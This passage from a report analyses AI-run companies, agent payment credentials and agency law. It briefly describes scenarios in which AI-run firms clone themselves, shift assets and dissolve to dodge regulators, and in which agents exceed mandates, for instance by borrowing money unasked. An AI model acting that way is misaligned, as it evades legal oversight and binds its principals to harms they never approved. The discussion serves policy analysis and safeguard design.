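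This objection applies less to the A-corp than to a scheme that makes the AI itself a person, because the A-corp keeps human owners and holds them responsible for preventable harm. But a victim would have to show that the owner could reasonably have prevented the harm. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay when they have used a company for fraud or injustice. That normally happens only after a lawsuit, and an owner who merely underestimated the risk may not have to pay.

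Some simple arithmetic shows why the company's own funds matter. A company that cares only about money is deterred from misconduct when

*p* × min(*F*, *A*) > *g*

where *g* is the gain, *F* the penalty, *p* the chance of having to pay it, and *A* the assets a court can reach. Suppose that misconduct would earn $30,000 and carries a 20% chance of a $500,000 penalty. A well-funded company expects to lose $100,000 and has good reason to behave. A company with only $50,000 expects to lose $10,000, so the misconduct pays. It would need more than $150,000 within a court's reach before the threat worked.

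#### Minimum capital

Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member. The state would admit AICs only to a supervised trial, with each test limited to 24 months, and would bar them from banking. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). In October, James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

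The member would have to put in enough cash, or investments nearly as safe and quick to sell, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or similar investments. The draft gives no figure for the minimum. The AIC could not pay money out to its member if the payment would leave it inadequately capitalized.

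The member would also have to add funds to the AIC when necessary, and creditors could enforce that duty. Suppose that the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC has assets of $400,000 and debts of $250,000. It passes the asset test by $50,000. If its agent then causes harm that adds a $600,000 liability, the member must contribute more than $550,000 for the AIC to pass again. Read literally, this duty removes much of the limited liability that the draft grants elsewhere. A court might read it more narrowly, and the legislature would do well to clarify the duty before anyone invests.

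The rules on who can be the member leave a bigger gap. The draft's general rules allow an individual, but its trial rules allow only Delaware entities, a term that excludes individuals. The duty to top up would therefore fall on another company, whose own owners have limited liability. Applicants would have to prove that they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but a well-funded company can run out of money within six months. A personal guarantee from a human, or money held by a third party, would be harder to evade.

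The member would also lose protection in some other cases, such as using the AIC for fraud or knowingly letting it operate outside its stated purpose. Counterparties would have to be warned that they were dealing with a temporary test that the state did not endorse. A warning helps a supplier, who can ask for payment in advance, but not a stranger whom the agent harms.

#### Compulsory insurance

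A minimum capital requirement high enough to cover a rare disaster would keep most small businesses out. Compulsory insurance could cover large claims at a lower cost, because many companies would share the risk. The European Parliament suggested this for some robots in 2017, comparing it to car insurance. Insurers could also inspect agents and charge more for dangerous ones or refuse to cover them. A company without cover could not trade.

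But insurance policies often exclude deliberate harm, and it is unclear whose intention would count when an agent acts alone. The Delaware draft would presume that an agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. That would help victims prove their case against the AIC, but an insurer could cite the same presumption to refuse payment. A law that made insurance compulsory would have to stop insurers from using that defence against victims. The draft's minimum capital test counts cash and similar investments, so an insurance policy would not satisfy it.

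### Does shutting a company down deter anyone?

When a human business is dissolved, its managers lose their jobs and perhaps their reputations, but an agent can start again under another name. *Human Indignity* (2018), a paper on the risks of legal personality for AI, describes an extreme case in which one AI-run company creates a "suicidal corporation" to do something illegal and then cease to exist. The company that ordered the act would be legally separate from the one that committed it.

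Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, develop this objection in a December 2026 paper. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports their scenario, in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and trade in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and creates new ones. The people running a rival company risk prison as well as fines, so the AI-run group can profit from offences that they would avoid.

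Arbel and colleagues' theory is a partial reply. The loss of the assets its agents need is what deters an A-corp, so dissolution matters only if a court can still reach those assets. A court that freezes the money before the agent can move it may achieve more than one that cancels the company's registration a year later. Limits on payments to owners matter for the same reason. The theory is of little help against a company that owned almost nothing to begin with, or whose assets are in a wallet that no court can freeze.

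Delaware's draft addresses some of this. Each participant would have to swear that it could terminate its agent, and officials could suspend a test and dissolve the AIC immediately. One AIC could not be the member of another, which would rule out a simple chain of them. These powers would work on a registered participant with money in the state, but not on the companies in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, which would have no reason to apply.

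Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre, like Knobel, think every company needs a human whom the law can hold responsible. They would require this human to have real control of the company, and would apply the rule to foreign companies that do business in a country as well as to those registered there. They also suggest changing international anti-money-laundering standards to keep companies without such a human from using banks. They concede that they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the responsible human. The requirement is still worth having, because a stand-in who faces prison may refuse the job, or at least charge more for it. Its effect would depend mostly on whether the human's control is real, so officials would need some way to check that the human could overrule the agent.

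### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed a law denying legal personality to AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws stop a court or agency from treating an AI system as a person, but they do little about companies run by AI. As Markovic explains, an AI-run company is an ordinary company with software in charge. The company is the legal person, so the ban does not apply to it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is more relevant because it would also bar AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

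In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human corporation, according to Markovic. If one country allows such companies, others will have to decide whether to recognise them, which was one of LoPucki's original concerns.

The 2017 European Parliament resolution that suggested compulsory insurance also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. Many AI researchers and lawyers objected that this would protect manufacturers. By October 2020, the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm was nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

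Baeyaert treats the Commission's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of the same retreat. The connection is loose, since the directive would have made it easier for victims to sue people and companies and would not have made AI a legal person. He is more convincing when he separates personality from liability, because the law can make an owner or developer pay for an AI system's acts without making the system a person. *From Slaves to Synths* adds that commerce does not require AI personality either, because American law on electronic transactions already gives effect to contracts that software makes for humans.

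## Credentials that identify an agent and its authority

Before a bank or shop accepts a payment from an agent, it needs to know which software is making the request, who the principal is, what the principal has allowed the agent to do, and whether that permission is still in force. The account-opening rules cover only the principal's identity, and the bank may have checked that years before the agent's first payment. Know-your-agent (KYA) schemes are meant to cover the rest.

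Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by the name the software gives itself and the internet address it connects from. Software can fake both, as Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post for the web security company Cloudflare. Legitimate agents can also look like attackers, because they often run on cloud servers and show none of the mouse movements or pauses of a human shopper. Lev Brodsky of the payments firm FinteqHub calls it a paradox that tools that protect payments from automated attacks now get in the way of legitimate agents (quoted in Daly, 2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*).

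JPMorgan blocks AI agents from shopping with a credit card that a customer has simply handed over, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). To tell an authorised agent from a thief with a copied card number, an issuer needs evidence that a thief could not copy.

### Digital signatures and verifiable credentials

That evidence is usually a digital signature, which relies on two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Software signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes a price in the signed message from $540 to $5,400, the check fails. Many systems also use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document, to refer to the document without including it in full.

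A successful signature check shows that someone with the private key signed the message, but not who, so the checker also needs a trusted list that links public keys to names. The schemes below differ mainly in who keeps that list and what the signed message covers.

A verifiable credential, such as a digital driving licence, is a signed statement about someone or something. Its holder can show it to a stranger, who checks the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer. Some formats let the holder reveal only part of the credential, so she can prove she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth. A mandate can take the same form. The principal signs a statement of what the agent may do, and the agent presents it to shops and payment firms.

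### One payment from mandate to receipt

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires that deterministic code check the mandates and that the screen where the principal approves them also work without a language model.

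AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may spend and from which card or account, and goes to the payment firms. Either kind can be "open", setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or "closed", approving one specific order.

Suppose that Ana, the majority owner of Larkspur Prints in the earlier example, wants 20 boxes of paper for at most $600 and doesn't want to be asked again. Following the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would work like this:

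1. Ana's agent drafts an open checkout mandate for the paper and an open payment mandate with the $600 limit. Ana reads both on the approval screen and confirms with her fingerprint, and the screen's software signs them. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so that other software cannot use them, and should also have an expiry time.
2. The agent finds a supplier and assembles an order for $540. The supplier signs the order, which fixes the goods and the price.
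3. The agent writes two closed mandates for this order. Both include the order's hash, and the agent signs them with its own private key.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the card details, such as a bank or digital wallet. This firm checks the signatures and the $600 limit, consults the card network if necessary, and returns a payment token.
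5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, which checks that this is the order it signed and that the goods meet Ana's conditions.
6. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. It then asks the card's issuer to approve the payment, as with any card purchase. The issuer can still refuse because of a credit limit or signs of fraud.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the supplier signs one for the order.

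If the cheapest order cost $640, the credential provider would reject it and could send the agent back to Ana. She would then have to approve a closed mandate herself, much as she would approve a purchase at an ordinary online checkout.

The procedure also limits what each firm learns. The credential provider sees the amount and the order's hash but doesn't need the list of goods. AP2 requires suppliers to use a type of signature that produces a different result each time, because an outsider could otherwise collect signed copies of likely orders, hash them and look for a match.

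In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the order's hash and checks that the mandates and receipts refer to one another. If they do, these documents are evidence of what Ana and each firm saw. However, one firm may not have the whole record. The agent and the supplier keep the part about the goods, while the agent and the payment firms keep the part about the money. AP2 sets no rules on how long they must keep these records or how an investigator obtains them, so a dispute about an old purchase could depend on whether the supplier saved its files.

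#### Weak points in the procedure

AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign the mandates with its own key after Ana approves them, and the other firms consult a list of providers they trust. This is convenient because Ana needs no key of her own, but the record then shows only that the provider vouched for her approval. If she later disputes the purchase with the provider, the main evidence against her comes from the provider itself.

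AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for another order unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule is a weak safeguard, since AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. Two suppliers could each receive a $540 order that fits Ana's limits, and neither would know about the other order. The credential provider would see both payment requests, so it is best placed to refuse the duplicate.

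The supplier checks whether its own sale meets the buyer's conditions, even though it earns money only if the sale passes. Someone else can use the signed record to repeat the check later, but this should discourage cheating only if such checks are actually made.

### The card networks' registers of agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol starts earlier, when an agent arrives at a shop's website. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an agent must pass Visa's vetting to receive its own signing key. Visa publishes the matching public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests, and the shop or a firm such as Cloudflare checks the signature.

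Lohe and Allen write that Cloudflare looks up the public key, then confirms that the signature has not expired and that its one-time number has not been used before. Cloudflare also reads a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and then verifies the signature. In their example, the signature lasts for one hour and covers the address of the website and the page. Someone who copied it could not use it at another shop or reuse it at the same one.

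The signature in that example does not cover an order or a price. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes further signatures for recognising the customer and for payment. In *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), Visa also promises merchants proof that the agent "has the user's permission to act". This is too strong if only the agent signs, since a faulty agent could sign without asking anyone. In that case, the merchant is relying on Visa's judgement that the agent is well behaved.

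Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same underlying method, Web Bot Auth, with a separate directory of agents registered with Mastercard. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth. Mastercard has released an open standard for the principal's instructions, called Verifiable Intent, which does much the same job as AP2's mandates. Concordium has a rival identity product, but its *Visa, Mastercard and Experian Built Agent Trust at the Payment Layer* acknowledges that Verifiable Intent is not tied to one payment protocol.

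A shop could combine these schemes, using Visa's directory to decide whether to let an agent in and an AP2 mandate to decide whether to accept its order. Recognising agents across directories is harder. Gordon reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on this in September 2026 through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

### Schemes outside the card networks

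Skyfire, an American payments start-up, issues signed tokens that can identify the agent, the platform running it and the person or company behind it. A token can also carry a means of payment. A merchant learns more about the principal from such a token than from an agent's signature alone, but has to trust Skyfire's checks. MetaComp, a payments company in Singapore, also has a know-your-agent (KYA) scheme. Two schemes with the KYA label may not check the same facts, so a bank that accepts either should ask what the issuer verified.

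Under ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, anyone can register an agent without a company's approval and receive a numbered token that points to a description of the agent's services. Separate registries record feedback from the agent's clients and the results of outside checks on its work.

An ERC-8004 entry shows that one party controls a particular number in a public register, but not who that party is, because registration requires no legal name. The standard warns that people can register fake agents in bulk to inflate a reputation. The number is a transferable token, so a buyer could take over an agent's number and its good reviews while replacing the software behind them. The same problem arises with the shelf companies discussed earlier, whose age makes a new owner look established.

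| Scheme | What a valid check shows | Who decides which agents or keys to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa approved sent this request | Visa |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | An agent registered with Mastercard sent this request | Mastercard |
| AP2 | The order fits limits signed by the principal or a trusted provider | The firms that accept the mandate, using their own or shared lists |
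| Skyfire | Skyfire vouches for the details in the token | Skyfire |
| ERC-8004 | The agent's operator controls a particular register entry | Nobody; anyone can register |

### Identifying instances and chains of authority

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would lead to information about the system, including its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They thought IDs were most warranted where a system can have large effects, such as in financial transactions. An instance ID is more specific than a key for each approved agent. If thousands of customers use copies of one shopping agent that share a key, an instance ID would show which copy made a strange payment, but the key would not.

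*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) focuses on authority. It proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another and give apps limited access to their data. One token would identify the user, another would identify the agent, and a third would record what the user allows the agent to do. Banks and software companies already use these standards, so this would need less new infrastructure than a blockchain register. South and colleagues also suggest letting people state permissions in everyday language, which software would turn into fixed rules that others can audit.

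Delegation is more complicated when one agent hires another. Suppose Ana's purchasing agent asks a delivery agent to book a van. The van company must check two signatures, one showing that Ana authorised the purchasing agent and one showing that the purchasing agent authorised the delivery agent. It must also confirm that the purchasing agent did not pass on more authority than Ana gave it. AP2 treats such chains as possible, but its current version does not include them.

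Checking each delegation chain separately is not enough to enforce a spending limit. If Ana limits the purchasing agent to $600 and it lets three helpers spend up to $600 each, no helper exceeds her limit, but together they could spend $1,800. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the firm that holds the funds is the obvious candidate.

The US standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, as PYMNTS reported. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a concept paper about how organisations could identify agents and control what they may access. This work could bring the competing designs closer, but private firms do not have to follow NIST's guidance unless a law or contract requires it.

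### The pilots of 2026

In October 2026, Visa began a pilot with BILL, which helps businesses pay bills, and Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect payment. According to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026), BILL's agent receives a payment token and instructions on what to pay and how. Billtrust recognises the agent through Visa's protocol, and the payment goes through without a human authenticating it.

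Invoices are a good place to start because many are recurring and predictable, and the buyer usually knows the supplier and has already agreed to the purchase. The pilot involves live payments, but reports from October and November gave no figures for payments, errors or refusals. Even a low error rate would be weak evidence of how well agents would choose their own suppliers and negotiate prices, which Daly considers a distant prospect.

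Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain unit, tested a signed mandate with Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company. Daly describes a Hyundai Card agent that manages a euro account in Frankfurt and requests currency exchanges when it needs funds. Kinexys verifies the agent's identity and authority and compares its request with the mandate. Kinexys's own agent can then carry out the trade, pass it to a human or refuse it.

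Hyundai Card called the test a success. 홍 (2026), in *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, describes mock transfers between fictional foreign subsidiaries. The test is evidence that two agents can complete the steps under a mandate, but it doesn't measure the error rate for real transfers. It involved only one agent on each side, and Kinexys plans to test one agent dealing with many others.

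Two other trials did involve purchases. Visa and Lianlian (2026) announced in July that an agent built by Lianlian, a Chinese payments company, had found a product sample and bought it from a supplier, with support from Visa's agent directory. PYMNTS's *Visa and BBVA Show AI Agents Can Pay on Card Rails* reports that Visa and the Spanish bank BBVA completed an agent payment in Europe, using a passkey to support the EU's customer authentication requirements. A passkey is a sign-in method that can use a fingerprint or face scan. These trials show that the systems can connect, but a single purchase provides almost no evidence about reliability.

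### When the signatures are valid and something is still wrong

Suppose Ana's agent orders 20 boxes of paper that is too thick for her press. The mandate was for "paper" and the price was under $600, so the order passes every signature and limit check. The agent wrote the mandate from its own understanding of her request, and Ana approved the wording without noticing that it left out the thickness.

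AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents signed mandates as the answer to agents that "hallucinate" (make things up) and buy the wrong item. Signed limits help with mistakes that a rule can catch, such as an order for 200 boxes, but AP2 requires each type of limit to have a fixed method for testing it. A maximum price is easy to test, whereas "good value" or "suitable for my press" is not, unless someone turns it into a list of accepted products. Principals who want protection will need to be more specific than most people are when they ask for help with shopping. The next section covers how far a mandate legally binds Ana to the purchase.

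#### The same key after a model update

A signing key, like an A-corp's certificate, stays the same when the provider replaces the AI model behind the agent, so an agent that Visa vetted in March could behave differently in June under the same key. Even without an update, the same request can produce different answers, according to the International Monetary Fund note that Gordon quotes. A test before approval can therefore only sample an agent's behaviour.

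A credential could include the model's version and lapse after each major update, forcing a new review. But providers change models and instructions often, and frequent reviews would be slow and expensive. Monitoring what the agent does is cheaper. Johnny Ayers, who runs the identity company Socure, lists continuous monitoring among the things a KYA scheme needs, according to PYMNTS. Monitoring catches a change only after it has begun to affect payments, so a new model should probably start with low spending limits.

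#### Cancelled permissions that still work

A signature remains mathematically valid after Ana, the principal, changes her mind. To stop the agent, she must cancel its permission, and the firms that check that permission must learn of the cancellation. Lohe and Allen explain that Cloudflare keeps copies of public keys to avoid fetching them for each request. If Visa withdraws a key, Cloudflare could continue to accept signatures that match it until it refreshes its copy.

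If an agent makes a $50 payment every ten seconds and a cancellation takes five minutes to arrive, the agent can make 30 payments worth $1,500 before it is stopped. A total limit of $600 would cap the loss at that amount if one firm sees all the payments and tracks the total.

AP2's specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. A short expiry works well for Ana's single order, but a mandate to reorder paper every month has to last much longer. When such a mandate is cancelled, it is safer to cancel the payment token too, because the credential provider or issuer can then refuse the payment even if the supplier still considers the mandate valid. This does not work for a self-custodied wallet, which depends on the built-in limits described earlier. The discussion of payment losses covers bank terms on cancellation and who pays for a late one.

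### Privacy and the power to exclude

A credential that proves more can also disclose more. Visa's protocol lets an agent share a customer's email address, phone number, loyalty number or a reference to a card on file, if the customer consents. This saves typing and lets a shop recognise a returning customer, but it also makes it harder to use an agent to shop around anonymously, especially if shops start requiring the data. AP2 protects privacy better because it splits information between the shop and the payment firms and lets the agent show only the relevant limits. Public blockchain registers carry the greatest privacy risk, because anyone who connects an agent's entry to a person may be able to follow the agent's payments for years.

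Privacy can also conflict with fast cancellation. If a shop checks a credential with the register at each purchase, it learns of a cancellation at once, but the register's operator could record where every agent shops. Checking a stored copy of the register's data avoids this, though the shop learns of cancellations later. That delay is usually acceptable for small purchases, but a $50,000 transfer justifies a live check.

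Whoever runs a widely used register also decides which agents can do business. Cloudflare planned a setting that would allow all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's bot defences. This is sensible for a shop, but an unregistered agent would face the full defences, and a provider removed from the register could lose access to many shops at once. Small providers and open-source projects, which may have no company to vet, are most at risk. The card networks also have a commercial interest in agents that pay by card.

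Concordium adds that a registration tied to one network is little use to an agent that has to prove its authority to a regulator or to a service that doesn't take cards. Concordium has a commercial interest in this argument, but the limitation is real. An open register like ERC-8004 has no gatekeeper, so nobody keeps out impostors. A more promising compromise would have several organisations vet agents against a published standard, give written reasons for refusals and allow appeals. Each shop would choose whose approvals to accept.

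## When an agent's act binds the person or company behind it

Ana almost certainly has to pay for the paper that is too thick for her press, because the order met her mandate and the supplier did not know which paper she needed. A court may have to decide whose act an order was even when every signature is valid. The answer also determines who owes the money when an agent borrows.

### Why software is not an agent in law

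In American law, agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, under the other's control. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of court-made rules that judges often follow. Section 1.04 defines a "person" as a human, organisation or other body that can hold rights and owe obligations, which excludes software. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine, and in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* she calls it an instrument of the person who uses it.

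Much of agency law depends on the threat of penalties against the agent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that software does not fear penalties and cannot consent to an agency relationship. A human agent who conceals whom he works for becomes a party to the contract and can be sued by the other side, whereas a supplier that deals with an anonymous AI agent may have nobody to sue.

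An essay in Communications of the ACM argues that the law should treat sophisticated programs as agents, because this would protect both their users and the people who deal with them. Users would gain the most, since an agent who exceeds his authority often does not bind his principal. The other party can normally claim against a human agent who exceeds his authority, but a program has nothing to pay with.

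### How a contract made by software binds its user

Courts treated machines as their owners' tools long before AI. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held that a car park's owner made an offer to drivers through its automatic ticket machine.

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, enacted in Minnesota as *Sec. 325L.14* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025), allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The term "electronic agent" is misleading because the Act's official commentary treats such an agent as a tool.

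Section 14 removes one objection to the contract, but it does not identify who owes the money. Under Section 9, an electronic record binds a person only if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove with any relevant evidence, including how secure the system was. A signed mandate would be good evidence. The federal E-SIGN Act, as quoted by the software company TinyFish, has a similar condition that the electronic agent's action must be "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind.

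Section 10 of UETA lets individuals cancel a transaction if they made an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, and had no opportunity to prevent or correct it. It probably would not help someone whose own agent entered the wrong number. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule more broadly, as covering any error the individual had no opportunity to prevent or correct.

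The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7 of the text, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, a court would follow any procedure the parties had agreed for attributing an automated system's act. Without one, the act would be attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, and an unexpected result alone would not change this. In the guide, UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. By these tests, the user would normally be Ana's company, Larkspur, even though a provider runs the software.

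The European Commission has considered adopting the model law or issuing non-binding recommendations, according to *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Businesses could also agree by contract on when an agent's acts bind them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May.

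### A loan the principal never wanted

Suppose Larkspur lets its agent pay suppliers' invoices. One Friday the account is $8,000 short, so the agent accepts a $30,000 loan from an online lender, though nobody at Larkspur wanted to borrow.

If a human bookkeeper had signed, the lender could try to show that she had actual authority, meaning that she reasonably believed, from Larkspur's words or conduct, that Larkspur wanted her to sign. Actual authority can include powers that nobody spelled out. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant can probably choose a $150 courier over $75 post, because a reasonable assistant would expect the manager to agree. Taking on debt is a much bigger step, and courts are slow to infer a power to borrow from a job paying bills.

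The lender could also rely on apparent authority. For this, it must reasonably have believed that the bookkeeper could sign, and the belief must come from something Larkspur did. The bookkeeper's own assurances are not enough. DeMott discusses two cases that show where the line falls:

- ***CSX Transportation v Recovery Express* (2006):** A man bought scrap railcars with a cheque for more than $115,000, which bounced. The seller sued a company that had given him an email address on its domain. The court held that the address showed some connection with the company, but not a power to buy railcars for it.
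- ***Kidd v Thomas A. Edison* (1917):** A record company told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to each recital's revenue. He promised them ordinary fees instead. The company had to pay, because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

An agent's registration with Visa, like the email address, shows a connection but no power to borrow. A signed mandate that allows loans of up to $50,000 is much stronger evidence, because it is Larkspur's own statement. An instruction never to borrow, written only in the agent's private settings, resembles Edison's secret limit. It would not protect Larkspur if everything the lender could see suggested the agent was allowed to borrow.

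These rules fit software imperfectly because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows". If the software is only a tool, a court would more likely ask whether the lender could reasonably treat the acceptance as Larkspur's own. Treating the software as a tool can be worse for the principal. Employers can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes on a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott allows no such defence for a malfunctioning program, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction.

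The likely results would be:

| What the lender saw | If a bookkeeper signed | If software signed |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate that allows such loans | Larkspur owes the debt | Larkspur owes the debt |
| A mandate limited to paying invoices | Larkspur probably does not | Larkspur probably does not |
| Larkspur's login and company details, with no stated limits | Depends on whether her position normally includes borrowing | Larkspur is at greater risk, because the acceptance came through its own system |

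Both sides therefore benefit from a mandate that expressly allows or forbids borrowing. Desai and Riedl observe that developers can build software to disclose its principal and the limits of its authority, whereas the law can only threaten human agents who fail to disclose theirs.

If Larkspur learns of the loan and spends the money anyway, a court may find that it ratified the loan, meaning it approved the loan afterward. If the loan does not bind Larkspur, the company generally still owes the $30,000 but not the agreed interest.

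### Mistaken trades in Quoine v B2C2

The leading decision on mistakes in automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a crypto exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's software cut off its market price data. The platform began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, and its orders matched B2C2's offers at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback in case market data ran short. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

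Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that this doctrine applies when one party is wrong about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. Four judges ruled for B2C2 and one dissented, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The majority found that the customers had been wrong about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract.

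The majority also had to decide whose knowledge counted, because a program has no knowledge of its own. It considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and that he acted to exploit the mistake. The evidence did not show this.

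B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, and its programmer had chosen the fallback price himself. An AI agent may choose a price that no human considered. Its developers know nothing about the particular deal, and its principal may know only the goal. A court could examine the principal's instructions and what the principal learned before the contract was formed. This would identify someone who told an agent to look for shops with broken pricing software, but it would be of little use for a deal the agent found by itself. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind counts but left the matter to judges.

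Under the model law's optional Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose Larkspur did want a loan, but its agent accepted interest of 190% instead of 19%. The lender would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a mistake. Larkspur's difficulty would be showing that it could not reasonably have expected the act, since AI errors are now well known. Its best answer is that the test concerns this particular act, and that expecting occasional errors is different from expecting a rate ten times too high. If the agent had accepted 24%, an honest lender would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and Article 8 would not help Larkspur.

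### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, reports that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given a customer false information and he had lost money by relying on it. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C.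 man*).

The decision carries limited weight because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. In a message to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the tribunal's analysis rather superficial. The case also concerned bad information, not a contract that the chatbot had made. The reasoning would still extend naturally to finance. If a lender's chatbot wrongly told a borrower that she could skip a payment, the lender could hardly justify charging her a late fee by blaming the software.

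### When the provider must compensate the principal

A principal who has to honour an unwanted contract may try to recover the loss from the agent's provider. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law, and the provider's terms are usually the first obstacle. Desai and Riedl expect those terms to disclaim any promise that the agent will work perfectly, as software terms commonly do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that US courts may refuse to enforce terms that place all responsibility on users if they find them unconscionable, or grossly unfair. British and EU law protect consumers from unfair terms but give businesses less protection.

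The principal could also sue for negligence by showing that the provider owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the loss. American and British courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. Exceptions exist, including for some careless statements, as in *Moffatt*. Carelessness is also hard to prove when the provider holds the test results and the logs of what the agent did.

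The provider itself may also be the customer's agent in law, since a company can consent to act for a customer even though its software cannot. It would then owe the customer a fiduciary duty, which Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes as one of the highest standards of care in law. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers whose job applicants its software screened. In 2025, the court allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action. The case arose under discrimination statutes and neither ruling found Workday liable, so it is only weak evidence of how a court might treat a firm that shops or borrows for its customers.

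#### The EU Product Liability Directive

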